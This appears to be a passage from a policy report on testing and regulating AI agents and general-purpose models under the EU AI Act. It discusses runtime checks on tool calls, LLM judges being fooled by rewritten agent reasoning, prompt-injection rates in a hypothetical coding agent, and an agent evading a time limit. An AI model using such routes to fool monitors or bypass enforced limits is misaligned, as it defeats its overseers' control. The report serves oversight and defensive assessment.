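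Another is that the system enforces certain constraints. A separate program can check each tool call before it takes effect and block it if it breaks a rule, for example when an agent tries to reassign a unit without a commander's approval. Testers can then examine the checking program without having to predict everything the model might propose. This works for precise rules such as "no payments above $500", but not for "follow the commander's intent", which is too vague for a program to check.

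Testers may also be able to show that an agent's behaviour has stayed within its normal variation. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and giving it a sample of the tasks the working version receives. If the frozen copy succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and the working version in 74, the difference could easily be chance. If the working version succeeds in only 66, chance is a much less likely explanation, and the operator should investigate. This comparison can reveal a change that nobody declared, although it may miss failures too rare to appear in 100 runs.

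Such evidence should expire on a set date or when a set condition is met, and a named person should be responsible for what remains uncertain. For example, an operator might let approval lapse after 90 days, when the agent gets a new tool, or when its success rate falls below 70%. The operator would then have to decide again whether to use the system.

Checking only the final result isn't enough, because an agent can reach an acceptable answer through unsafe steps. A language model can act as a judge and review each step, but an attacker may be able to fool it. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They therefore recommend using such judges to find problems and decide which to examine first, but advise against relying on them for certification.

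Systems with several agents need their own tests. In a 2024 experiment, combining two models produced unsafe results in 43% of attempts, although each model alone did so less than 3% of the time. Such effects can be hard to measure. The reported effects of seven of ten newer designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Richard and colleagues didn't assess methods for showing that human supervision works, because this requires experiments with people and a stable baseline for the system. This is a large gap because states' rules for autonomous weapons rely heavily on human judgement and control. Requiring an operator to approve each action doesn't show that the operator has the time and understanding to reject a bad one.

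### Developers' thresholds

AI developers' safety policies also have two steps. A developer defines a dangerous level of capability, then adds safeguards if a model reaches that level or if testing can't rule out that it has. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the EU's Code of Practice.

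Separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and other dangers partly make up for general-purpose AI's lack of a single function. Each threshold works like a small characterisation with its own test and response, but a danger that nobody has listed triggers no response.

Unlike a commander's orders, the safeguards usually apply to everyone who uses the service. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions may also obstruct a vaccine researcher, unless the developer can verify who is asking. Developers also have to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the filter. If a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce filters or restrict access, so its assessment before release has to cover what people could do after removing the safeguards, as OpenAI tried to do when it tested gpt-oss.

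Thresholds are also only as reliable as the assessment behind them. A developer that searches badly for a model's best performance may conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards.

### Duties by model and by purpose

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model's category depends mainly on its general properties, while a system can become "high-risk" because of what its provider intends it for. (The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.)

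According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate text, images or audio and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules for these models. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

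The main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A law passed in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address attempts by providers to avoid the high-risk category by describing their systems vaguely. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it, for example if the terms forbid using an assistant in recruitment but a brochure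 shows it ranking job applicants.

DLA Piper (2026) says this amounts to a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, so the final wording may differ. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify.

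The author draws two comparisons with the weapons text, one about purpose and one about human involvement. The CCW characterisation leaves purpose out, but the AI Act makes it central, so the Commission has to prevent evasion by examining how a provider presents its product and what the product can do. Software that recommends a target stays outside the CCW category as long as an officer really makes the choice, whereas under the Commission's draft guidance, a system that makes a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and can't use the exemption for preparatory tasks.

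One new EU rule considers both what an AI system is made for and what it can do. The Omnibus bans systems made to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans selling a system that lacks reasonable safety measures against creating such images, even if the provider intended it for something else. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Legislators can write such a rule for a harm they can describe precisely, but they would struggle to write one for every possible misuse of a general-purpose model.

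### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes an existing model or system may take on a provider's legal duties, depending on who they are and what the change affects.

| Change | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The original developer fine-tunes its own model | It counts as the same model, and the developer's duties continue |
| Another company fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the original training compute | The company is presumed to be the provider of a modified model, with duties limited to the modification |
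| Another company fine-tunes the model with very little compute | The company usually doesn't become a model provider |
| A company turns an ordinary office assistant into a high-risk recruitment tool | The company can become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes only the instructions |
| A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The company can become the system's provider |

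The first row follows Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which explains that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies. The last two rows come from Article 25 of the Act, as the European Commission summarises it in the draft guidelines. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on that article.

The one-third test can't detect fine-tuning that uses little compute. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company then fine-tunes it with three passes over 1,000 worked answers of 5,000 tokens each. This takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a third of the original compute is about 220,000 times as much.

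Such a small amount of training can still change what the model does, as the experiments with very small data sets showed. The amount of compute a modifier used is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the legal test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that compute is only an "indicative criterion". Technology's Legal Edge adds that the assessment is case by case. In principle, then, the Commission could treat a company that trains a model to help with cyberattacks as the provider of a modified model, even if the training used little compute. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third compute threshold. A small company reading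 the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it has nothing to assess.

A modifier that doesn't know the compute used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, can use a fixed figure instead. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the figure is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is about 3,700 times the compute in the example.

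The practical argument for a high threshold is that many companies adapt models for harmless purposes, and imposing full duties on all of them would be expensive. If the original developer has already tested what cheap fine-tuning could bring out, repeating that work for every adaptation may add little. This argument is weaker when the original assessment didn't include fine-tuning, or when the modifier has data or methods that weren't available at the time.

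The Commission could measure behaviour directly instead. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the original and modified models' ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average score hides. Suppose each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but only 60 of these are the same questions. Their scores are equal, even though the modification changed the result on 20 questions.

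Direct tests require more resources than counting compute, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose looking for features of the training that predict behavioural change. They don't set a threshold, and they doubt that developers will soon be able to bound the effects of fine-tuning in advance. Comparing abilities could also miss a change in propensity. If fine-tuning mainly stops a model from refusing harmful requests, the model's results on ordinary mathematics and science questions may hardly change.

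### A coding agent that changes twice

In an example made up for this report, a company tests a coding agent that works in one folder, has no network access and stops after two hours. A programmer approves each repair. The company later gives the agent internet access and then replaces its model with a fine-tuned version. The table shows which original findings need to be re-examined after each change.

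| Original finding | After network access | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| It repairs 60% of the test bugs | Reopened: it can look up instructions or published fixes | Reopened: the rate may rise or fall |
| It can't attack other computers | Reopened: it can now reach them | Reopened: its skill may have changed |
| It refuses harmful requests | Needs a check with the new tool | Reopened |
| It ignores malicious instructions hidden in files | Reopened: it now reads text from strangers | Reopened |
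| The operating system keeps it out of other folders | Needs a check for new routes, such as online storage | Stands |
| The scaffold stops it after two hours | Needs a check: it may start jobs on other computers | Stands |
| The programmer notices bad repairs | Needs a check if repairs now depend on online sources | Reopened: it may make different mistakes |

Limits enforced by separate software mostly still work after fine-tuning, because they don't depend on how the model behaves. Network access can undermine them by creating ways around them that the original tests didn't cover. The tests the company has to repeat therefore depend on what changed.

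It also has to test the two changes together. Suppose the agent reads 200,000 web pages a day across all its runs, and one page in 10,000 contains malicious instructions. If the original model follows 5% of them, the company can expect one incident a day. If fine-tuning raises this to 20%, it can expect four. Testing the original model with network access would give too low an estimate, and testing the fine-tuned model without network access would find no incidents of this kind. The company could also restrict the agent to approved sites. If only one page in a million on those sites is malicious, it can expect about one incident every 25 days, even with the fine-tuned model.

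EU law might not require a new assessment after either change. The fine-tuning would probably use far too little compute to meet the one-third test, and an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk. But using the same agent to evaluate programmers for promotion could make it a high-risk system once the high-risk rules apply, even with the same model and tools. An engineer would be more worried about the network connection than about this new purpose.

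### Regulating the use or the model

One reason to regulate use is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A hospital that uses it to suggest diagnoses needs different tests and supervision from a publisher that uses it to correct spelling. The organisation that chooses the setting knows which tools the model has and who its mistakes will affect. Testers can also support claims about defined missions and enforced limits more easily than claims about everything a model might do. Rules on use can also cover small specialised systems that fall well below any compute threshold.

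Rules on use work only if users are willing to follow them or someone can stop violators in time. A bank can enforce limits on its own agent, but a criminal group that downloads a model will ignore them. Inspecting millions of users is also much harder than inspecting a few developers, and a customer may lack the access to test the model properly.

The main argument for regulating the model is that its developer can test it once with expert help, fix a weakness for everyone who uses its service, and delay release if the danger is too great. Preventing misuse at this stage matters most when a single case could kill many people, because punishing the user afterwards would do little good.

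Rules for models also have weaknesses. If regulators choose models by size or training compute, they will burden some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones. If they rely on capability tests, they face the difficulty of proving that a model can't do something. Strict rules may also favour large companies that can afford the tests, and safeguards designed to stop the worst users can obstruct everyone else.

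Whether to rely on rules on use or rules on the model depends on who can still control the system when the danger arises. Rules on use are the natural starting point for accidents in hospitals, banks and armies, because an identifiable organisation can restrict the system and retest it. For deliberate misuse with catastrophic effects, a regulator also needs rules on the model. If the model's weights are to be made public, those rules have to take effect before publication.
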